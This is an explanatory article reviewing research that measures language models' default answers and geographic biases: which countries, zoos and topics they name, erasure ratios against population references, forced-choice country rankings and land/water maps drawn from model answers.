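Here T is the temperature, p(i) is the share of runs that produce the answer i, and δ is the share another answer must exceed to count. For "zoo", the default is the San Diego Zoo, which may be the only answer at a low temperature. As the temperature rises, others appear, such as the Schönbrunn Zoo in Vienna and the Prospect Park Zoo in New York. The strength of the default is the temperature at which the share of any one of these other answers first exceeds δ.

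The idea is simple and needs no access to the model's internals. Janowicz and colleagues present it as a starting point for later studies, and it has several weaknesses. One is that the result depends on δ. If only two answers compete and their scores differ by g, the runner-up passes δ at

T = g / ln((1 − δ)/δ).

When GPT-5.1 is given the prompt "Name a country, please.", g is about 0.5, so the strength is 0.17 if δ is 5% and 0.36 if δ is 20%. The wording of the prompt affects the strength even more than δ does. For "Please name a country.", the strength is below 0.01 with δ at 5%, because Canada and Japan are almost tied. Anyone who reports the strength of the default for "country" would therefore have to average over many paraphrases.

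The formula also depends only on the strongest competitor. By this measure, GPT-5.1 has a weak default for countries because it readily names Canada as well as Japan. But it named no third country until the temperature reached 1.0, so a user hoping to hear about any of the other 190 or so countries would consider the default strong.

Finally, temperatures aren't comparable across models. If one model's scores are all twice as large as another's, it needs twice the temperature to produce the same answers. Its defaults would then look twice as strong even if both models gave identical answers at their usual settings. A curve of the effective number of answers at each temperature doesn't depend on δ and includes all the competitors, but it has the same scale problem.

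### Zoos, wetlands and cities

A single category could be a special case, so *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 297 types of geographic feature from GeoNames, a database of place names. The method, category production, comes from cognitive psychology, where researchers ask people to name members of a category and record which ones they mention. People asked for a bird, for example, tend to say "robin" sooner than "penguin".

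All 11 models consistently named the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo. Ten named the Everglades in Florida when asked for a wetland, and eight mostly named Paris when asked for a city. Across all feature types, the places were disproportionately in the United States and other Western countries. The most common answers tended to stay the same at different sampling temperatures.

Liu and colleagues plotted diversity, averaged over the categories, against temperature. In the ten models this analysis covered, the effective number of places typically rose with temperature, though they warn that a higher temperature may reduce accuracy.

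*Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* interprets the results through psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory. According to the theory, people see some members of a category as better examples than others, rather than defining the category by a strict rule. For instance, a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. On this reading, the skew in the answers reflects a similar grading in the model's internal representation of each category.

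The experiment with "please" makes this harder to accept without further evidence. Moving "please" from the start of the request to the end can hardly make Japan a better example of a country, so the share of answers must also reflect something about the request or how the model has learned to reply to requests. Researchers would have to examine the activations to show that the category itself has a graded structure inside the network.

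The agreement between models is informative, but it is weaker evidence than 11 independent results would be. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some also train on the outputs of other companies' models. Either practice could produce a shared default for zoos.

### Topics when the prompt has none

Asking a model to name a country still sets the category of the answer. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, looked at which subjects a model chooses when the prompt names no topic. They wrote 36 short prompts in six styles, including conversational openings such as "Actually,", statements such as "I want to talk about something.", openings of academic texts such as "This study analyzes", and single punctuation marks.

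Kwon and Zou tested 16 models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1.0, for a total of 256,000 texts. In 6.8% of the texts, the model began repeating the same phrase, and Kwon and Zou cut those texts off where the repetition started.

Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then gave each text a broad category, such as mathematics, and a narrower one, such as topology. It chose its own labels instead of picking from a list. Kwon and Zou discarded the 3.8% of texts for which labeling failed. Most of the rest fell into 123 categories, from law to cooking, but the model families divided their output among these categories very differently.

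| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts at an advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Llama's most common category was literature, at 9.1%, and it also often wrote about psychology and philosophy. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Models from the same family mostly had similar topic shares, even when they differed greatly in size, but the two DeepSeek models were an exception.

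One of the tested models also labelled the texts, which could bias the results, so Kwon and Zou had two other models, from Google and Anthropic, relabel about 33,000 of the texts. Any two labellers agreed on 72–75% of them, and all three agreed on 63%. Many disagreements were between neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and biology. With every labeller, programming and mathematics made up more than half of GPT-OSS's output, so the main contrast between families doesn't depend on which model did the labelling. The exact shares vary by labeller, especially for subjects that are easy to confuse. Kwon and Zou checked only about 200 labels themselves, and not systematically.

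The prompts can also influence the topic without naming one. For example, "Let's think step by step." names no topic, but people often use it when asking a model to solve a maths problem. Kwon and Zou found that mathematics and programming were the most common topics after prompts of this kind, while the openings of academic texts produced more medicine and biology. When they split the prompts into halves with the same mix of styles, the topic shares hardly changed. So the results don't depend on individual prompts within a style, but a different mix of styles would give different shares. Comparisons between model families are safer because every model received the same mix.

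Kwon and Zou say that the subjects a model chooses are a poor guide to what it is good at. Their example is law, which accounts for less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts, although they say the model does not necessarily perform worse than others on legal tests. The conclusion is plausible and fits the distinction between allocation and recall, but one subject is little evidence for it. For the legal tests, they cite a 2023 paper that introduced a benchmark two years before GPT-OSS came out. Researchers could test the claim better by checking whether topic shares correlate with benchmark scores across many subjects.

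All 16 models had undergone further training after pretraining, so the study doesn't show the defaults of base models. Kwon and Zou removed the chat template, the markup around each message that separates the user's words from the model's. Without it, a chat model tends to continue the text somewhat as a base model would, but its later training still affects the probabilities. Traces of that training appear in the output, where more than a quarter of the repetitive passages from Qwen and from GPT-OSS contain phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know".

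### Pretraining or later training

The simplest explanation for a default, that the model saw it most often in its training data, fits some defaults much better than others. It fits the San Diego Zoo well, since a famous zoo in a large English-speaking country probably dominates English text about zoos. But it doesn't fit countries well, because English text almost certainly mentions the United States more often than Brazil or Japan, yet neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-5 mostly answers "the United States". Janowicz and colleagues add that word frequency alone doesn't easily explain why moving "please" changes the answer, or why the two models differ so much.

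These objections don't rule out pretraining as an explanation. The frequency that matters is how often a country follows a request for an example, which may differ from how often it appears in text overall. An American writer who needs an example of a country may well avoid the United States. OpenAI also doesn't publish its training data, so GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may have learned from quite different text.

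Some evidence suggests that later training narrows the range of places a model names by default. *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* found that GPT-3.5 Turbo named more varied places than later GPT models. An earlier study of six models, *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2025), also found that less advanced models could produce more diverse content than the best ones. Janowicz and colleagues suggest that changes in alignment training, or efforts to reduce false statements, may have narrowed the answers. But successive models also differ in their pretraining data, size and design, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

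Comparing models before and after alignment training is a more direct way to test its effect. Janowicz and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Murthy, Ullman and Hu, who concluded that alignment training reduces the diversity of concepts in models' answers. This is evidence that alignment training narrows answers in general, but it doesn't show that the training made Japan or Brazil the default country.

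Kwon and Zou tested the effect of the chat format by asking 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the chat template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver, as Jiang and colleagues had found in 2025. Without the template, the same models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Later training had therefore left these alternatives in the network but made them less likely in the chat format. Kwon and Zou illustrate the difference with a plot and examples but don't give a diversity score, so the size of the effect is unclear.

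There is a plausible reason why later training would have such an effect. Developers often reward a model for good answers and penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. In the standard form of this method, the ideal result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where p₀ is the probability before this training, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If Japan and Canada start out equally likely and earn the same reward, they stay equally likely. But suppose that the reward for Japan is higher by 0.2, perhaps only because of noise in the system that assigns rewards, and that β is 0.05. The odds then become e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the model answers "Japan" 98% of the time. A tiny preference that means nothing could become a strong default this way, and a different one in each model. The experiments on countries don't test this explanation,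 so it remains a conjecture.

A cleaner experiment would give the same text, such as "The first country that came to mind was", to a base model and to its chat version without a template. Any difference in their completions would come from the later training. Asking the chat model for a country with and without the template would then measure the template's effect. Neither Janowicz and colleagues nor Kwon and Zou ran this experiment.

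Even this design would not fully separate the two causes, because developers now often include instructions and exam questions in the pretraining data. For some base models, the most likely text after an empty prompt is a maths or coding question. GPT-OSS's tendency to bring up programming could therefore come from pretraining, from later training on reasoning problems, or from both.

### When the user supplies context

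People rarely ask a chatbot to name a country for no reason. They might ask for a landlocked African country whose capital is N'Djamena, or for somewhere warm to go in February. A default is arguably harmless if it disappears once the request says what the user wants.

Kwon and Zou's explanation of their results supports this reply, since they argue that an explicit task strongly guides the output and can bring out detailed knowledge that never appears in the model's default answers. *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* also offers some support, because changing the concept or the geographic scale in the prompt could make the answers more diverse. If a few words of context can change a model's answer from Japan, its default answer to "Name a country" may matter little in practice.

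However, context can leave several options open, and a model may have a default among them. For example, many countries are warm in February. "Wetland" is more specific than "place", but 10 of the 11 models still named the Everglades.

People also use models for tasks that need variety, such as inventing characters or generating test data. Janowicz and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 50 realistic people representative of the greater Los Angeles area and repeated the request eight times. Even with this context, the 381 usable characters were mostly between 25 and 54 years old, and some occupations appeared too often.

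The same sampling procedure can measure whether it usually does. A researcher could write a few hundred realistic travel requests, run each one many times, and calculate the effective number of countries for each request and across all requests. If each request has a narrow set of answers but the sets differ, the model is responding to context. If Japan leads for most requests regardless of the traveller's budget, interests or dates, the default persists and affects people who never asked for just "a country".

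## Comparing a model's coverage of the world with a reference

Counting a model's default answers can show that it answers "Japan" 84% of the time, but not how far that is from a reasonable share. To judge that, a researcher needs a reference distribution, such as each country's share of the world's population. The result depends as much on the choice of reference as on the model's output, because the same country can be underrepresented relative to one reference and overrepresented relative to another.

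### Scoring "I live in" for 127 countries

*Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) introduces a five-step measure that uses a model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers.

1. Give the model a prompt such as "I live in" and compute the probability that each of 127 country names comes next. If a name has several tokens, multiply their probabilities. If a country has several names, such as "UK" and "United Kingdom", add the results.
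2. Divide each country's probability by the total for all 127, so that the shares add up to 1. This removes continuations such as "a small town".
3. Repeat with other phrasings. ChatGPT reworded a starting sentence, and the researchers kept 16 versions and varied the subject ("He lives in", "You live in") to get 955 prompts.
4. Average the shares over the prompts, either with equal weights or with more weight on phrasings to which the model gives a higher probability.
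5. Compare the averages with each country's share of the world's English speakers.

The study uses English speakers as the reference because the models learned from English text. The figures come from a Wikipedia list, and the study covers 127 countries because the list did.

### The erasure set and ER

Let q be a country's share in the reference and p its share in the model's predictions. A country belongs to the erasure set S at ratio r if

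q / p > r.

At r = 3, for example, the set contains every country whose reference share is more than three times its predicted share. The size of the set shows how many countries the model underpredicts. A second quantity, ER, shows by how much:

ER = Σ q ln(q / p), with the sum running over the countries in S.

The logarithm depends on the ratio between the shares, so even a small country can contribute. The weight q makes populous countries count more. If a model underpredicts Eswatini and Nigeria by the same factor, each adds one to the size of the set, but Nigeria adds far more to ER.

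Here is an example with three countries.

| Country | Reference share q | Model share p | q / p | q ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | −0.203 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.122 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.277 |

At r = 3, only C is in the erasure set, so ER is 0.277. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is the sum of the whole last column, 0.196.

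ER is larger than the KL divergence, even though it adds up only some of the same terms, because terms can be negative. ER leaves out the terms for A and B. The model overpredicts A, so A's term is −0.203, which more than cancels B's 0.122.

Schwöbel and colleagues chose r = 3 because it was the whole number at which ER came closest to the KL divergence, and they describe this as a mathematical heuristic. The two are close at r = 3 because the positive and negative terms that ER leaves out happen to cancel, so the match is not evidence of how much underprediction is harmful.

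They also mention an alternative based on a US employment discrimination guideline, which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as substantially different. This corresponds to r = 1.25. At that threshold, B joins the erasure set and ER rises to 0.399. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), which applies the idea to the captions of image datasets, uses r = 1.5. Since no value is clearly right, it is best to report ER at several thresholds.

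The result also depends on whether a researcher averages over phrasings before or after computing ER. Suppose a country's reference share is 10%, and the model gives it 1% after one phrasing and 19% after another. Its average share is 10%, so the averaged predictions show no erasure. But if the researcher computes ER for each phrasing first, the country contributes 0.23 for one and nothing for the other, an average of 0.115. Schwöbel and colleagues report both versions. They found some erasure with every phrasing, so their result doesn't depend on a few phrasings.

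### Results for ten early models

The study covered four sizes of GPT-2, three of GPT-Neo, the larger GPT-NeoX and two open reproductions of Meta's LLaMA. All are base models from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

GPT-2 assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Five countries were in the erasure set of all ten models at r = 3: Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. Another 17 were in at least one model's set, and the remaining 105 were in none. Model size made little difference.

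To look for the cause, Schwöbel and colleagues counted mentions of each country in the Pile, the text collection used to train the GPT-Neo family. Measured against English-speaking populations, the Pile had an ER of 0.46, the same as GPT-NeoX. GPT-NeoX's ER was only 0.08 when the reference was each country's share of mentions in the Pile. The model's distribution of countries was therefore close to that of its training text, which already contained most of the gap with population. As they acknowledge, this is a correlation, though a strong one. The chat models' defaults described earlier, such as "Japan", seem to follow the frequency of mentions much less closely.

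Schwöbel and colleagues then trained the smallest GPT-2 to lower its ER. After five passes through the training prompts, ER was also much lower on held-out prompts, although it fell less on those with new verbs. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by about 5%. A developer could use this method to correct a skew, but a low ER after this training wouldn't show that the model had learned more about Nigeria.

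### Newer measurements

Companies often don't give researchers full access to the token probabilities of their leading models, so recent studies mostly analyse the text that models write. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models the same 44 questions in 12 languages. The questions don't name a country, but their answers depend on it, as in "What is the emergency phone number?" Annotators wrote the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country, and another language model then identified which countries' answers each response contained.

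For every country, they divided the share of matches in the models' responses by the share expected from the answer key. A result below 1 means underrepresentation, so this is roughly the inverse of the erasure ratio. In French, the models overrepresented France and underrepresented Haiti, Congo and Mali. In Spanish, they overrepresented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States and underrepresented countries such as Bolivia and Honduras.

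The United States was also prominent in languages that few Americans speak. Across the 11 languages other than English, responses contained the American answer 50% of the time, compared with the 26% expected because countries sometimes share the same answer. Models sometimes gave the American answer instead of the local one, such as the date of the US constitution in reply to a question in French, but more often they added it to a correct local answer.

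Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. This training made coverage more even among countries that share a language, but increased the bias towards the United States. They attribute both changes to the trained models' tendency to list several answers, and the increase in US bias correlated with the number of answers (r = 0.95).

However, part of this result comes from how it was measured. A response counts as American if the US answer appears anywhere in it, while the expected 26% is based on one answer per response. A model that listed the answer for every country would get a high US score without favouring the United States. A fairer test would check whether American answers appear in such lists more often than, say, Indian or Brazilian ones.

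*StereoTales* (2026) instead counts the regions of origin of characters that 23 models invented. With English prompts, 37.4% of the characters came from Latin America, 33.3% from North America, 6.6% from South Asia and 3.4% from sub-Saharan Africa. With world population as the reference, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would both be in the erasure set at r = 3, since about a quarter of the world's people live in South Asia and about 15% in sub-Saharan Africa. According to *StereoTales*, the high Latin American share may come from later training meant to represent Americans of Latin American origin, but that share is about twice the Hispanic and Latino share of the US population.

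These figures change greatly with the language of the prompt. Characters came mostly from South Asia when the prompt was in Hindi, and mostly from Europe when it was in Italian or Ukrainian. A coverage score from English prompts therefore doesn't describe the model as a whole.

It also may not describe the products that people use, because some of them attach the user's location to a request. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) added a country to requests unrelated to place. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati, one model compared time to a tide in Kiribati. Llama 3.1-8B mentioned the country in 0.04% of its responses when it wasn't given this information, and in 31.7% when both the system instructions and a user profile named the country. Gemini 3 Flash reached 24.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached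 11.1%.

### The choice of reference

Each possible reference answers a different question.

| Reference | What a mismatch shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| World population | The model mentions places out of proportion to the people who live there | Ignores the language of the prompt |
| Speakers of the prompt's language | The model neglects people who could have written or read the text | Figures are often self-reported, and missing for many countries |
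| Equal shares | Some countries come up more often than others | Treats Tuvalu like India |
| Mentions in the training text | The model departs from its data | Accepts any skew in the data, which may also be secret |
| Supply, such as universities per country | Recommendations don't match what exists | Depends on who compiled the list |

Mor-Lan and colleagues' results show how much this choice matters. The researchers give each country roughly equal weight and conclude that models effectively erase small countries that share a major language. But they also found that a country's score is only about 0.19 higher when it has ten times as many speakers of the language.

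The scores of a country with a million speakers and one with 100 million would differ by about 0.38, for example 0.8 and 1.18. The models underrepresent the smaller country if all countries should get equal shares, but greatly overrepresent it if shares should follow population, because it gets about two thirds of what the larger one gets instead of a hundredth. Population explains only 41% of the variation in scores, so an individual country may be far from this pattern.

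For recommendations, the supply of available options seems a natural reference. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) asked three small open models to recommend universities to 360 invented students of 40 nationalities. Depending on the model, 52–80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom. The paper's reference for judging each country's coverage was the 1,503 universities in a global ranking.

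The formula corrects for the size of a country's university sector twice. It takes the share of the country's universities that the model recommended at least once, then divides by the country's share of all universities in the ranking. If a country has n ranked universities and the model recommends k of them, the result is about 1503k / n², capped at 1. Any country with up to 38 ranked universities therefore gets the maximum if the model recommends just one of them, even once in thousands of answers. The raw shares for the United States and the United Kingdom are easier to interpret.

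### When underprediction counts as erasure

"Erasure" suggests harm as well as a low number. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that anyone who claims to have measured it should specify six things:

- the target, meaning who or what the system erases
- the object of analysis, such as a summary or a set of probabilities
- the background conditions, meaning the unjust patterns that the output might reproduce
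- the base knowledge that the output should reflect
- a better alternative to the observed output
- the way in which the output de-emphasises the target compared with that alternative

They find the 2023 study unclear on several of these points. It doesn't explain why a model's probabilities should match the distribution of English speakers rather than, for example, the model's users. It also isn't obvious that probabilities are the right thing to examine. The harm it targets is ambiguous too. If a model rarely completes "I live in" with "Pakistan", it might be neglecting Pakistan, or it might be treating Pakistanis as unlikely speakers of English. These would be different harms, and fixing them would require different data.

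Schwöbel and colleagues answer the objection about probabilities by pointing out that common sampling methods discard unlikely words, so generated text should underrepresent the same countries even more. The objection about the reference is harder to answer. A language model is trained to predict text, and fewer people say in English text that they live in Nigeria than the number of English speakers there would suggest. A model that reflects this is predicting accurately. Whether it should reflect this depends on its use, and the answer may differ between an autocomplete tool and a program that invents characters for a textbook.

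The measurements are still valid. A researcher can state precisely, and easily check, that a model gives Pakistan less than a third of its share of English speakers. To call this erasure, the researcher must also argue that the share of English speakers is the right reference for the task.

### A census as the reference

The earlier request to GPT-4o for residents "representative of the greater Los Angeles area" has a more obvious reference, because it asks for a sample of a real population. Of the 381 usable characters, 35.4% were Hispanic or Latino, 26.8% non-Hispanic white, 19.7% Black and 17.6% Asian. Janowicz and colleagues found too many Black and white characters and too few Hispanic or Latino ones compared with demographic statistics for 2020.

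In the 2020 census, Los Angeles County was about 48% Hispanic or Latino, 26% non-Hispanic white, 15% Asian and 8% Black. The share of Black residents in GPT-4o's output was therefore about two and a half times the county's. None of these four groups would be in the erasure set at r = 3, but Hispanic and Latino residents would be in it at r = 1.25.

The excess of white characters over the county's figure is doubtful. It is about one percentage point, which could easily be chance in a sample of 381. "Greater Los Angeles" can also include neighbouring counties such as Orange and Ventura, where the white share is higher, so the excess might become a shortfall with a wider boundary.

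Janowicz and colleagues then gave the lists to new GPT-4o sessions, said that the book would be a crime story and asked which characters had a criminal record. Less than 6% of the characters GPT-4o chose were white. They compared this share with arrest statistics from the Los Angeles police, but they warn that such statistics have racial biases of their own and that the difference does not prove racial bias in the model.

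The list of characters is arguably a better reference for this step, because it contains everyone the model could have chosen. White characters made up more than a quarter of the list but less than 6% of those chosen, a ratio of at least 4.5. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ethnicity, since the characters also differed in age and occupation. A researcher could isolate it by changing only the ethnicity in a character's description.

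### Names split into several tokens

Measures based on probabilities can be distorted because some country names consist of more tokens than others. One tokeniser splits "Uganda" into "U", "g" and "anda". Schwöbel and colleagues warn that names with several tokens tend to get lower probabilities, and cite earlier work that found this mostly affects poorer countries.

Multiplying the token probabilities is valid in itself. If "U" has a probability of 0.01, "g" has 0.2 after "U", and "anda" has 0.95 after "Ug", the probability of "Uganda" is 0.0019. "U" may be more likely than the whole name because it can also begin other words.

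But a model may assign some probability at every step to continuations that make no sense. If it assigns them 10% each time, a three-token name keeps 73% of the probability it should have and a one-token name keeps 90%. This lowers the longer name's probability by about 19% relative to the shorter one's. The model would have to assign them 42% at each of the two extra tokens to cause a threefold gap. Splitting names into tokens could push a borderline country into the erasure set at r = 3, but it is unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

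Averaging the probability per token would overcorrect. The geometric mean for "Uganda" in this example is about 0.12, which would rank it above a country whose single token has a probability of 0.05. It is safer to sample thousands of completions from the model and count how often each country is named, regardless of how many tokens its name takes.

Some researchers use the way a tokeniser splits names as evidence. Tokenisers tend to split uncommon names, so a city with its own token probably appeared often in the text used to build the tokeniser. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) checked which cities with more than 100,000 people were in BERT's vocabulary. The vocabulary contained 46 of the 67 in the United Kingdom but only 2 of the 92 in Nigeria.

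Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, used four indicators of weak geographic coverage. The first checks whether city names are in a model's vocabulary. The others test basic geographic knowledge, look for geographic distortions and map differences in performance. Across ten models, they found that Western countries were overrepresented and several regions of Africa, Eastern Europe and the Middle East were underrepresented. The vocabulary check covered 4,916 cities, according to *When Models Map the World*, a blog post about the study. BERT has tokens for London and Paris but not for Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso.

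The vocabulary indicator doesn't require running the model, and it seems to predict something about what the model knows. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared about 48,000 names of towns and cities and found that a GPT model located places more accurately when its tokeniser split their names less.

Still, a token that matches a place name doesn't always refer to the place. "Reading", "Nice" and "Mobile" are cities but also English words, and "Jackson" is a common surname. Such overlaps probably raise the scores of English-speaking countries. Developers also build the tokeniser before they train the model, so the tokeniser's vocabulary can't show what the model learned.

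### Forcing a choice between two places

All these methods measure how often a model mentions a place. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) looked instead at how a model ranks places when it must choose between them. Between March and May 2025 they sent GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They also instructed the model to pick one and answer with just the name.

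They compared 197 countries, as well as US and Brazilian states, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods of London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. Their 311 comparisons included safety, the quality of bread, and which place had smarter or smellier people. For each comparison, they asked the model about every pair of countries in both orders, which took 38,612 questions. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost one if the model chose the other country both times, and got zero otherwise. Its total could range from −196 to 196.

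The model ranked high-income countries highest for "smarter" people, along with some emerging economies such as China and India. It put most African countries in the lowest group, with Chad last. It ranked France first for bread and "artsy" people, Iran first for poetry and Costa Rica first for "vibes". When asked where people were more beautiful, it tended to rank richer neighbourhoods and those with more white residents higher.

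About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal, which Kerche and colleagues don't separate. A tie means that the model changed its answer when the order of the countries was reversed. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions, such as those about stupidity or ugliness, and least common for subjects such as safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect this is because training on human feedback discourages offensive answers about people more than judgments about societies.

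Forcing a model to choose between two countries can bring out associations that ordinary conversation hides. When asked openly for the best country in the world, ChatGPT gave several criteria and a selection of countries for each. That reply doesn't show that the model places Chad below almost every other country for intelligence. The method also works without access to the model's probabilities. Asking about each pair in both orders corrects for a bias on some questions, where the model always chose the country named first.

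The results from Kerche and colleagues don't show how strong an association is, because the researchers set the temperature to 0.1, which turns a slight preference into a nearly certain answer. If a model would choose Germany over Brazil 60% of the time at temperature 1, it would do so about 98% of the time at 0.1. Two runs of the question would then agree about 97% of the time. Kerche and colleagues found the same rate of agreement when they repeated questions, so the model's consistent answers are compatible with quite weak preferences.

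The scores may also make a model's ranking look more orderly than it is. Kerche and colleagues found that choices weren't always transitive. A model could choose A over B and B over C, but C over A. If these were the only three countries compared, each would win once and lose once, so all would score zero. Three countries that tied every time would also score zero, even though the model's answers would be very different.

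A choice also doesn't show what the model "believes". "Which country has smarter people?" has no accepted answer, and the instruction doesn't allow the model to say so. The model could be reproducing a stereotype, predicting what most writers would say or using national income as a guide. Chad's position in the ranking is evidence of an unfavourable association in any of these cases, but it doesn't show which one applies. The questions also name Chad 392 times for each comparison, so they don't measure how often the model would mention it unprompted.

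To explain the rankings, Kerche and colleagues describe five types of bias: availability (some places have more accessible data), pattern (frequent word associations), averaging (a single dominant narrative), trope (stereotypes) and proxy (measurable substitutes such as numbers of start-ups). These are plausible, but too flexible to test with the rankings alone. A lack of data explains why Western Sahara ranks last for musicians, but it also helps to explain why Iran ranks first for poetry, since one famous tradition can dominate a thin record. We therefore can't use it to predict whether a country will rank high or low.

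Kerche and colleagues also claim that language models amplify long-standing inequalities between places, and Kerche and Graham (2026) repeat the claim in the title of a press release, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*. To show amplification, a study would have to compare the rankings with a measure of the inequalities themselves, such as income or the amount written about each country, and find that the differences between places were larger in the model's rankings. Kerche and colleagues leave statistical comparisons with other measures to later papers and describe their discussion as interpretive.

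## Drawing a model's map from its answers

Kerche and colleagues combined millions of one-word answers into rankings of places. A researcher can also combine a model's answers into a map, by asking it the same question about thousands of points on the globe and shading each point according to the answer. The model answers each question independently of the others. The map shows where the model's knowledge of positions is detailed, vague or wrong.

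### Land or water

*How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* (2025), a blog post by an author who goes by henry, made such maps in four steps.

1. Choose points at regular intervals of latitude and longitude. Most maps in the post have one point every 2 degrees, or 16,200 in total. Halving the interval quadruples the number of questions.
2. Send each point to the model in a separate conversation and tell it to answer only "Land" or "Water".
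3. Read the probabilities of the two words and rescale them to add up to 1. If "Land" has a probability of 0.60 and "Water" 0.20, the point's land probability is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.
4. Shade each point by its land probability on a flat map.

For most models whose probabilities he couldn't read, henry asked about each point four times at temperature 1 and counted the answers. These maps have only five shades and are noisy. A point where the model would answer "Land" 90% of the time has a 66% chance of appearing as certain land.

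Henry expected a drawing to be a caricature with little connection to what the model knows, so he didn't ask for one. *GPT4GEO* (2023) had used a method closer to drawing, asking GPT-4 for about 50 coordinates along the outline of a country, lake or river. In such a list, the model can use the coordinates it has already written to choose the next one, which it can't do when each question is asked separately.

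These maps may also understate what a model knows. Someone who can sketch Africa from memory may not know what lies at 12° N, 15° E (N'Djamena). One reader of the post had earlier asked GPT-4 to draw countries with code, and thought the drawings showed far more knowledge than its land-or-water map. Another proposed checking whether a model's drawings and its land-or-water map contain the same errors, which would suggest that both rely on the same stored information.

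### From blobs to coastlines

In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the maps change with model size. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, answers "Land" for every location. At 1.5 billion parameters, the map shows some land in the northeast and little in the southwest. At 7 billion, smooth masses appear roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be. In larger models, Africa and South America become recognisable and the edges improve.

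Size doesn't fully explain how good a model's map is. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, but its map is worse than the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's. A Qwen model trained further for programming did much worse than the general version. In *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, a short post recommending the experiment, Willison (2025) calls Gemini 2.5 Flash's map one of the better results. All of these judgments were made by eye.

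The experiment covered only instruction-trained models, so it can't show how instruction training changes a base model's map. But differences in later training can affect the answers. A version of Llama 3.1 405B with different instruction training answered more confidently, and the chat version of one OpenAI model produced a very different map. A reader compared the change in the OpenAI model's map to turning up the contrast in an image editor. If the comparison is right, the training changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge of where land is.

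*Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, 2026) compared base and instruction-trained versions of models by asking for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous towns in France and measuring the distance to the true positions. Among larger models, the base versions were generally more accurate, though Qwen 32B was an exception. The base version of Mistral-Small-24B had the lowest mean error, 87 km. Among models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, only the instruction-trained versions gave enough usable answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the small base models had learned less geography.

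The comparison is imperfect even for larger models. Decoupes and Guille excluded any version that failed to give readable coordinates for more than a quarter of the towns. A version that failed on a fifth of them stayed in, and its mean error would be too low if those were the towns it would have located least accurately.

They also drew a map of France by joining the predicted positions of towns near the border. An early Mistral model with 7 billion parameters produced a badly distorted outline, mostly because it had trouble writing negative longitudes. Brest, at about 4.5° west, moves some 660 km east if the minus sign is dropped. The map may therefore understate what the model represents about Brittany, because the longitudes there may be wrong only in their sign.

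### Scoring a map

Henry chose not to score his maps, because he thought a ranking would lose much of what made them interesting. Anyone who wants to compare many models needs a score, but plain accuracy is misleading. Water covers about 71% of the Earth's surface, so a model that always answers "Water" is right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving land and water equal weight:

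balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of land labelled correctly + share of water labelled correctly).

The third row of this table is an invented model that puts blurry continents in roughly the right places.

| Model | Land correct | Water correct | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Water" | 0% | 100% | 71% | 50% |
| Always "Land" | 100% | 0% | 29% | 50% |
| Blurry continents | 70% | 75% | 74% | 72.5% |

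On plain accuracy, the blurry map is barely better than no map at all. Balanced accuracy shows how much the model has learned.

These shares should be measured by area, not by the number of grid points. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a grid cell's area shrinks in proportion to the cosine of its latitude. A cell at 60° has half the area of one at the equator, and one at 80° has about a sixth. Antarctica has about 9% of the world's land but more than a quarter of the land cells in an unweighted grid, so unweighted shares would greatly exaggerate the error of a model that left it out.

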